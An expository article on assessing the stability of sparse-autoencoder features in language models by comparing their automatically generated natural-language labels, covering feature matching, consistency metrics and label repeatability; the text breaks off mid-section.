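# Judging whether learned features are stable by comparing their natural-language descriptions

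## What it means to call a learned feature stable

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. Much of this work involves identifying small parts of a network and giving each a short description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the practice, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Researchers then compare descriptions. Two training runs that each yield a part described as "legal clauses" may not have found the same thing, so the matching descriptions are not enough to call it stable.

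A conclusion about stability drawn from comparing descriptions may well be right, but people use "stable" for several different comparisons, and a description is only indirect evidence about the feature it describes.

### Units, and the trouble with neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A unit is any single component whose activation a researcher can read, and the most obvious example is a neuron. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a neuron is one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer. It consists of a column of weights followed by a nonlinear function, and it fires on an input when the resulting number is positive.

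Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated inputs, so no short description fits them. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Sharing can cause little error when concepts are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts, each present (1) or absent (0), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads a positive $h$ as the first concept and a negative $h$ as the second makes a mistake only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept appears independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each concept. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are.

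A neuron can mix concepts even without superposition. Shi and colleagues also point out that two concepts can lie along perpendicular directions and still both show up in every neuron if those directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. In that case, the mixing comes from the choice of coordinates.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Either way, it makes sense to look for better directions than the neuron axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, with the task of rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models:

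$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each index $i$ is one feature. Its encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and bias $b_i$ decide when it fires, and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on activity:

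$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| .$$

The penalty pushes most features to zero on most inputs. Another common design, the TopK SAE, keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

A layer with only two numbers and an SAE with three features can illustrate the arithmetic. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart: $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$, $\mathbf{d}_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The encoder uses the same vectors, and the biases are zero. If the layer's activation is $(-1,\,1.73)$, the three dot products are about $-1$, $2$ and $-1$. ReLU turns these into $0$, $2$ and $0$, so only one feature fires even though both numbers in the activation are nonzero. The decoder returns $2\,\mathbf{d}_2 = (-1,\,1.73)$, up to rounding. If the concepts for the first two features are both present at strength 2, the activation is $(1,\,1.73)$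 and the dot products are $1$, $1$ and $-2$. The right two features fire, but at half the right strength. If all three concepts are present equally, the activation is zero, the same as when none is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

Real SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

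SAE training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. The loss penalizes reconstruction error and activity, but has no term for whether a feature corresponds to anything the model uses. Several different sets of directions may therefore satisfy the objective about equally well, which is why the stability of SAE features is in question.

### From activating text to a label

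Nobody can read through 34 million features by hand. The standard alternative goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions correlated with the true activations. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that only slightly more than 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It also acknowledged that these explanations describe how a neuron relates to the input text but not its downstream effects. The team was already comparing explanations with one another. Willison (2023) quoted a passage on his blog about turning each explanation into a text embedding (a vector that places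 similar texts close together) and clustering the results.

The same approach is now used for SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) describes a pipeline that first runs the model over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature fires. The explainer, a language model that writes the label, gets 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One feature fired in excerpts such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The scorer, a language model that sees the label but not these excerpts, then tries to tell new activating passages from non-activating ones.

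*Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares its own method with two common ones that use different prompt formats. One gives the explainer each token with its activation value, and the other keeps the text in natural form and marks the activating tokens with delimiters.

### Stable across what?

In the narrowest sense, a feature is stable if it reappears when the SAE is retrained with a new random seed and the same model, data and SAE design. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's stability as the probability that an independently trained SAE contains a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The share of features that are stable depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it falls from about 64% to almost zero as the number of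 simultaneously active features rises.

Across layers of one model, the question is whether a feature at one depth has a counterpart at another. Across training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, the model itself has changed. Separate SAEs fitted to these checkpoints have no common numbering that could be used to track a feature. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that 32 SAEs, each fitted to a different checkpoint of the small model Pythia-160M, shared no feature index across training.

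Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a narrower task, raises a different problem because researchers often keep the old SAE and labels. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the model Gemma 3 1B on a logical-inference dataset and passed its activations through an SAE from before the fine-tuning. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.960 for the raw activations but only 0.557 for the feature activations. Chopra froze the SAE and looked up existing descriptions, so the decoder directions and labels could not change. The features fired with different strengths, and an unchanged label is no evidence about that. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a more severe case, in which ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that links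 images with text, left the old SAE reconstructing activations less well than a vector of zeros would.

The broadest claim of stability is that two different models have the same feature. Their activation vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, in which case the angle between the feature directions is undefined.

A feature can fail to reappear in these comparisons for different reasons. If it disappears under a new seed, the difference comes from the SAE, because nothing else changed. If it disappears between two checkpoints, each with a newly trained SAE, the model may have changed or the SAE may have reached a different solution. Distinguishing the two requires comparing seeds at a fixed checkpoint.

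### What stays the same: direction, behaviour or label

Two units that a matching procedure treats as counterparts (a matched pair) can be compared in three ways, one of which is geometric and compares their directions. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should prioritize consistency. They count two SAEs as strongly consistent when their feature vectors are the same up to reordering and rescaling.

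A unit's behaviour has two parts: when it fires and what its firing causes. Templeton and colleagues claimed separately that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces relevant changes downstream. One part can be easy to describe when the other is not. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in the model Gemma 2 9B whose activation makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs on which it fires.

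The label is the third thing, and the only one of the three that a person or a language model has to write.

There is some evidence that a feature's direction and behaviour settle at different times. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and followed about 50 long-lived features in each model. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the features' firing patterns already correlated highly with their final form, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. This result should be discounted somewhat because the method favoured features with steady firing. It matched features between checkpoints if their firing correlated at 0.5 or more, then selected the ones that persisted. The result still shows that judging stability by direction and judging it by firing can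 give different answers for the same features. A label written from activating text would presumably match the judgement based on firing.

### Why people compare labels anyway

Labels are cheap to produce, which is one reason to compare features by them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200. EleutherAI, the research group behind their pipeline, had earlier estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model writing the labels, compared with about $200,000 for prior methods. Labels are also readable and searchable. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool that lets a user type "plant" and see which layers have features with similar descriptions.

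The best reason, though, is that labels are comparable where weights are not. Two models of different widths have no common vector space, but their labels are both in English. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) uses words as the bridge even between images and text: a language model gets one description based on visual inputs and one based on language, and scores how far they refer to the same thing. (Behaviour can sometimes cross the gap too, if both models can process the same inputs.)

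Song and colleagues give another reason to care about stability. If features are consistent across runs, researchers can match them and reuse the old labels instead of starting again. The converse claim, that similar labels indicate stable features, needs its own support.

### The chain of inference

The inference has four links once somebody has paired the units:

$$\text{unit} \rightarrow \text{sampled examples} \rightarrow \text{label} \rightarrow \text{similarity score} \rightarrow \text{claim of stable meaning}$$

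The pairing of units has to be independent of their descriptions. If a researcher picks each unit's partner by finding the closest description, high agreement is guaranteed and carries little information.

The examples used to describe a unit have to represent the full range of inputs on which it fires. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest activations gives specific labels that miss the rest of the range, while sampling evenly across activation strengths can give labels too broad to be informative. The description also depends on which text the examples come from. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment on the language model BERT in which one coordinate supported three confident but mutually incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of text. Two researchers using different text could therefore label the same unit differently and conclude that they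 had found two units.

The step from examples to label requires an explainer that produces similar labels when rerun on the same unit and different labels for different units. Feldhus and Kopf warn that labels are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of explainer, and that explainers tend towards broad, generic summaries. A convincing label is also no evidence that a unit is more meaningful than a random direction. In the BERT experiment, human annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for real coordinates and in 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

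Label similarity is a score for how close two labels are in meaning, and it should not depend on their wording. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) computes it from text embeddings and from a token-by-token comparison, while the cross-modality work just mentioned uses a language-model judge. That judge is instructed to give full marks when one description is a specific instance of the other, so a breed of dog matches "dog" perfectly. This rule is reasonable for judging whether two units concern the same subject, but a unit that fires on every dog and one that fires on a single breed differ on most of their inputs.

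The last step, from a high score to a claim of stable meaning, is the most demanding. Units with different meanings must seldom receive such similar labels, and the labels must cover the part of behaviour that the claim is about. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two ways to read a label. One can read it as the claim that a unit fires on all and only the inputs that refer to a concept, or as the claim that the unit carries the concept's causal influence through the model. If two labels both come from input text, their agreement is relevant to the first claim but provides little evidence about the second.

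All this fits into the odds form of Bayes' rule, where "agree" means that the two labels pass some threshold of similarity:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

Agreement between labels is evidence that meaning is stable only if labels agree more often for pairs of features with the same meaning than for pairs with different meanings. If labels agree for 80% of same-meaning pairs and 10% of different-meaning pairs, agreement multiplies the odds that two features have the same meaning by eight. If the explainer often uses generic phrases and the second figure is 60%, the factor falls to 1.3. The relevant different-meaning pairs are also harder to tell apart than random ones, because a matching procedure selects near neighbours.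 And if a researcher already knows that two units fire on almost the same inputs, agreement between labels written from those inputs may add almost no evidence, since the overlap in inputs alone will tend to make the labels agree.

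## Pairing the units to be compared

Comparing labels across training runs requires deciding which labels to pair, and feature numbers can't be used to match them. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reordering a trained SAE's features leaves its function unchanged if each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction move together, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Training does not favour any order, so feature 4,012 in one run is no more related to feature 4,012 in the next run than to any other feature in that run.

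DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that earlier success in matching its features across adjacent layers depended on the shared seed.

### Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching

The usual procedures begin with a table of cosines that has a row for each feature of one SAE and a column for each feature of the other. The cosines are normally between decoder directions. Here is an invented table for two SAEs, A and B, with three features each:

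| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, A3 is matched to B3, and B2 is left unmatched. The result depends on which SAE one starts from. If we take the largest entry in each column instead, B1 and B2 are both matched to A1, and A2 is left unmatched.

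One-to-one matching uses every feature exactly once and maximises the total. Three features allow six assignments. The best one pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.95, even though A1's closest counterpart is B1. If A1 is paired with B1 instead, A2 gets 0.40 at best, and the total is 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.60. Real dictionaries (a dictionary is an SAE's set of decoder directions) have far too many assignments to list, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of features.

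On real SAEs the two methods mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbour. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour rule with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped almost completely (0.978, where 1 means identical sets). But two methods can agree on which features have a match and still pair them differently. With a cutoff of 0.7, both methods count A1 and A2 as matched and A3 as unmatched, but they give A1 different partners. This doesn't change the count of stable features, but it does change which labels are compared.

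### The mean correlation coefficient

A one-to-one matching also yields a single score for two whole dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their position paper, use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\max_{M}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j)\big|$$

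Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, $n$ is the number of features in the smaller one, and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings of $n$ pairs. Taking the maximum removes the effect of order, and using cosines removes the effect of scale, because a cosine does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. For the table above, the score is 1.95/3 = 0.65. Averaging the nearest-neighbour cosines instead gives 2.05/3, or about 0.68. When the dictionaries are the same size and no cosines are negative, as here, this average is always at least as high as the matching score.

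The absolute value means two features with exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is generous, since SAE activations are normally not negative and a feature that adds a direction has a different effect from one that subtracts it.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features across the two SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for features that got the same partner both times and 0.33 for those that did not. Paulo and Belrose therefore call a feature shared if the encoder and decoder matchings agree on its partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this definition, 42% of the features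 were shared, compared with 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

The remaining features, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, might appear in other runs. To find out, they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that goes to zero, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation. Still, the orphans are not obviously worthless, since a good number have labels that predict their firing well.

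Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Comparing only two runs is therefore still useful, because one extra run is enough to classify most features correctly if they nearly always or nearly never reappear.

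### Why TopK SAEs look stable in one paper and unstable in another

Song and colleagues report far more encouraging results. For TopK SAEs, the mean correlation coefficient between runs was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, the highest of the seven SAE designs they tried on each model. A standard ReLU SAE reached only 0.47 on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose had instead found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

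The gap between 0.82 and 42% arises partly because the first is a mean and the second is a share above a threshold. If 70% of matched pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the other 30% have 0.40, the mean is 0.80 and 70% of pairs are above 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80, the mean is the same but every pair is above 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives both kinds of figure for the same SAEs on Pythia-70M, with a mean best-match cosine of 0.79 and 64% of features having a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve differential equations, sensibly reports the mean together with the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

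This cannot be the whole explanation. Paulo and Belrose's averages of 0.72 and 0.33 are for two groups that together include all their features, so their overall mean must be below 0.72. Some of the remaining difference may arise because their score includes encoder weights, while Song and colleagues compare only decoder directions. The rest must come from the SAEs themselves.

Dictionary size is one possible explanation. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they increased the number of features, and their Pythia SAE had twice as many as the one Song and colleagues trained on the same model. An experiment by Song and colleagues on synthetic data, where the true features are known, suggests why. When an SAE had 160 features to represent 80 true ones, it recovered the true features well (a mean correlation of 0.95 with them), yet two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77. An SAE with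 more features than it needs learns several good approximations of the same true feature, and different runs learn different ones. When an SAE had only 80 features for 800 true ones, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60. Size alone is hardly decisive, though, because the Gemma SAEs had 65,536 features and still scored 0.79.

The choice of hyperparameters probably matters more. For each SAE design, Song and colleagues tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest agreement between runs. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M they tried values of $k$, the number of features active at once, from 20 to 640, and the winner was 20. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as $k$ rises. Selecting for consistency is a fair way to support the claim that high consistency is attainable, which is the claim Song and colleagues make. It does not tell a researcher what to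 expect from an SAE that somebody else trained for good reconstruction. (Training length points the other way. Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens, and in their own tests longer training increased the overlap.)

TopK also has theoretical support. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition if no two different combinations of at most $k$ of its features produce the same activation vector. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem showing that if two such dictionaries both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of data with $k$ features at a time, they must be identical up to order and scale. On synthetic data that roughly meets these assumptions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 at recovering the true features, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. But SAEs do not reconstruct language model activations perfectly, and nobody can check whether the data are varied enough, so Song and colleagues treat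 their scores on real models as empirical evidence and not as a guarantee.

The reversed ranking of TopK and ReLU SAEs is harder to explain. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many dead features, which hardly ever fire. One-to-one matching has to pair these too, which lowers the mean. This could explain much of the reversal, though neither paper tests it.

### Frequency, crowding and weight penalties

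Agreement also varies widely within a single SAE. In the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues sorted matched pairs by how often the features fire. The 127 rarest pairs, firing at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean cosine of 0.51. The largest group, of about 10,000 pairs, averaged 0.84, and the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. Agreement rose with firing frequency, but the rarest and most frequent groups contain about 1% of the pairs, and the standard deviation within the large middle group was 0.21. Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent trend. All nine runs shared the most frequent features and none shared the rarest, but many orphans fired more often than the typical shared feature.

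Frequency is a weak predictor of whether an individual feature will recur. *Neighbor Crowding* tries to predict recurrence from a single training run, using six easily computed statistics. With frequency alone, the classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using all six statistics raised this to 87%. The best single statistic, at 82%, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

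Two checks suggest that features did not pass the 0.7 threshold by luck, which could happen in a crowded region, where some direction in the other SAE is bound to lie nearby. First, when the researchers rotated the second dictionary at random, which kept its internal geometry but destroyed any correspondence with the first, no pair reached 0.7. Second, matched features in the real dictionaries fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The 87% is still somewhat inflated, because the test left out features that recurred in only one of the other two runs, which are presumably the hard cases. All runs also saw the data in the same order, which probably makes their features easier to match.

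The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. It worked on GPT-2 only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to that model. It still needs several initial training runs to provide the examples of stable and unstable features it is fitted on.

Instead of predicting which features are stable, one can try to make more of them stable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared size of the weights when training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the share of live features that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the features died. At $k=40$ the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from fewer than about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty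 works mostly by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare it with an SAE that was small from the start. The penalised SAE also left fewer labels to compare, since their labelling pipeline produced a valid label for only 185 of the 300 features they sampled from it, against all 300 from the ordinary SAE.

Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of the features had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas *Neighbor Crowding* reports 64% for TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, but that seems unlikely to account for such a difference. Seed stability evidently depends on the details of training, so a figure from one paper is weak evidence about an SAE from another.

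### What the pairing rule does to a comparison of labels

Choosing pairs by their labels is circular, and the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. If two unrelated features have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting labels that count as similar, comparing one feature with 16,384 candidates will turn up about 16 similar labels by chance, and the closest may look like an excellent match. The same search would succeed almost as often in the SAE of an unrelated model.

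Pairing features by when they fire only partly avoids this problem. Pairing them by decoder direction avoids it best, because the explainer never sees the directions. Song and colleagues' finding that pairs with closer directions also have more similar labels is therefore informative.

Comparing features by their decoder directions ignores when they fire. Li (2026) shows this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using SAEs for image models. Li copied an SAE, kept every decoder direction in place and shuffled the encoder weights among the features. Each feature and its match in the copy have a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the match fires on inputs that used to activate a different feature. None of these pairs passed Li's test of whether removing either feature changes the model's output in nearly the same way. Labels written from activating inputs would also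 disagree, and a researcher who looked only at decoder cosines would wrongly attribute the disagreement to the explainer. Paulo and Belrose guard against this by requiring the encoder matching to agree as well.

One-to-one matching creates a different problem, because every feature gets a partner whether or not it has a real counterpart. In the small table, A3 and B3 are paired at 0.30 because neither has a better match available. Such forced pairs can dominate an average. Suppose the average label similarity is 0.9 for real counterparts and 0.3 for forced pairs. If 42% of the pairs are real for one SAE and 80% for another, their overall averages are 0.55 and 0.78. A reader might conclude that the second SAE's labels are more repeatable, when the labelling was equally good in both and only the share of real pairs differed.

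Nearest-neighbour matching with a cutoff avoids forced pairs, but it can match several features to the same partner, whose label is then counted several times. Sometimes this is right, because one SAE may use several features for what another represents with one, and one-to-one matching cannot capture that. But the pairs are then not independent. If ten features match a single feature with a broad label such as "punctuation", ten agreements are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

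A cutoff also limits the result to the features in pairs that pass it. If 42% of the SAE's features are in pairs above 0.7, and labels agree for 90% of those pairs, then matching labels support the stability of about 38% of the SAE's features, not 90%.

A cosine cutoff may be the wrong tool for pairing features across layers. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a feature in one layer and a feature in the update that the next layer's feed-forward block adds together predict a feature after that update. They tested each case by removing the update feature. In 88% of the 38,125 cases with a strong effect, neither contributing feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the resulting one. On Gemma 3 4B the figure was 54%, counting only the highest-ranked candidates. A low cosine between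 layers is therefore poor evidence that two features are unrelated. The results do not show that cosine matching misses counterparts, however, because a feature that helps to produce another need not mean the same thing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) proposes comparing features across layers as distributions instead.

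## Writing the labels and measuring how repeatable they are

After a matching procedure has paired the units, an explainer labels them. It may label the same unit differently from one run to the next, so different labels for a matched pair do not by themselves show that the two units differ. Researchers first need to know how much the labels for a single unit vary.

### Corpus, explainer and prompt

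The text corpus determines which features get a label. On 10 million tokens of web text, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, 15% fired no more than 200 times and 1% never fired. A feature that never fires has no examples to show the explainer, so it can't be included in any comparison of labels.

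Among features that did fire, the choice between these two corpora hardly affected label quality. The median detection score, which measures how well a scorer picks out activating passages using the label, was 0.74 with one and 0.76 with the other (guessing gives about 0.5). But equally good labels can still differ. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues labelled the same features on four corpora. One feature of Pythia-160M got a label about bacterial species and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on a corpus of source code. Both labels may be correct if the feature represents something like "virus" in general.

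Beyond a certain level of explainer ability, changing the explainer similarly seems to affect the text of a label more than its quality. Paulo and colleagues got median detection scores of 0.75 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.74 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.74 with human-written labels (for only 100 features), while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.70. Van der Ben and colleagues gave Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini the same ten passages for each feature. On Pythia, the average detection scores were almost equal, at 0.643 and 0.637, but the average cosine similarity between the two explainers' labels was 0.85, lower than the 0.89 between labels that Gemini Flash wrote from different passages. Part of the difference may be style, since GPT-4o mini tends to write longer labels.

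The prompt has had less testing. Paulo and colleagues found that median detection scores stayed between 0.73 and 0.74 whether or not the prompt listed activation strengths or asked the explainer to reason step by step. The instructions about what to leave out might matter more. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that it need not mention uninformative examples, whereas van der Ben and colleagues ask it to describe the pattern common to all the examples and to say if that pattern is unclear. For a feature that fires on two unrelated kinds of text, the first prompt could produce a specific label for only one kind, and the second a broad label or a statement that the pattern is unclear, though neither paper tests this.

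### Narrow labels and vague labels

The choice of activating examples affects labels more predictably. The strongest examples tend to produce narrow labels, while a sample from the whole range of activations can produce vague ones. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that the explainer labeled from its strongest examples as being about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When the examples came from the whole range, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The second label had a detection score of 0.93, against 0.74 for the first. The feature apparently responds partly to the string of letters, which the strongest examples did not reveal.

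Sampling widely can also produce a poor label. For another feature, the strongest examples gave a label about food, often leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. A random sample from the whole range gave a label about tokens that "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. If the weaker examples have little to do with food, a label meant to cover all the examples may only be able to describe their grammar.

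Across more than 500 features, the median detection score was only slightly lower for labels written from the strongest examples (0.72) than for labels written from either kind of wide sample (0.74). The labels from the strongest examples were better at rejecting text that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weak activations, and these two effects partly cancel in the score. Testing on the strongest examples alone would have hidden the misses, but Paulo and colleagues tested each label on ten bands of activation strength.

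Narrow labels can make different features look the same or similar features look different. If one training run produces a feature for every use of "buff" and another produces a feature for protective buffers only, labels written from the strongest examples could be identical, although the features fire on different text. Conversely, two features may fire on nearly the same passages about food but with different strengths, so that one gets a label about leftovers and the other a label about restaurant meals.

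Vague labels mostly cause false matches, because a description like "tokens near prepositions" fits many features. Mixing the two sampling methods is worse. The two buffer labels describe the same feature, so a researcher who labelled one SAE from strong examples and the other from a wide sample would find differences even if the SAEs were identical.

### Labelling one unit several times

Suppose the labels of matched pairs have an average cosine of 0.86. Whether this is low depends on how similar two labels of the same unit would be. If they would average 0.95, matched units get clearly less similar labels than a unit gets when an explainer labels it twice. If they would average 0.87, the labels give almost no reason to think that the matched units differ. This benchmark is the repeat-label ceiling. For $n$ units with $m$ independently written labels each, it is

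$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{r<s}\mathrm{sim}(\ell_{u,r},\,\ell_{u,s}),$$

where $\ell_{u,r}$ is the $r$-th label of unit $u$. With five labels per unit, the inner sum runs over ten pairs of labels. Each label needs its own sample of examples. Rerunning the explainer on the same passages would give too high a ceiling, because two matched units will almost never supply it with exactly the same passages.

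Van der Ben and colleagues provide the numbers for such a ceiling, although they collected them for another purpose. They used one SAE for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each feature, they took the 100 passages from the Pile that activated it most strongly and drew five random samples of ten. Gemini Flash wrote one label per sample. The average cosine similarity between labels of the same feature was 0.892 for 239 Pythia features and 0.878 for 159 Apertus features.

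These figures hold only for the conditions that produced them. All the passages came from the top 100, so the ceiling may well be lower for labels written from the whole range of activations. The ceiling also falls when the explainer or the corpus changes. With two explainers and identical passages, the average cosine was 0.853 on Pythia and 0.841 on Apertus. Across four corpora, it was 0.840 on Pythia and 0.824 on Apertus. A researcher who compares two SAEs labelled by different explainers can therefore expect an average cosine of no more than about 0.85, even if every feature recurred perfectly.

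The scale is compressed, so small differences between these numbers can matter. One Apertus feature got a label about titles and headings on the Pile, one about passive constructions on Wikipedia and one about assembly language on source code. Van der Ben and colleagues could see no common concept in these labels, yet the average cosine between them was 0.814, only 0.064 below the Apertus ceiling. A drop of a few hundredths can therefore mean that a label is unrelated rather than reworded.

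Some features also have a much higher ceiling than others. One Pythia feature's labels had an average cosine of 0.883 over five draws, and another's had 0.964. If a match from a second training run had a label that scored 0.88 against theirs, it would be as close as a repeat label for the first feature but noticeably less close than one for the second. Relabeling the features in the comparison is therefore better than using a ceiling from a general sample. A few hundred features are enough for an average, so the extra work is small.

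### Similar labels, unstable scores

Researchers usually score labels as well as compare them. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a label that comes out the same every time also scores the same every time, using detection, simulation, fuzzing and purity. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activations from the label, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones. Purity measures whether the strongest activations fall on text that fits the label. The researchers varied the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the wording of the label (three paraphrases of each original), one at a time. They used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout.

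They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

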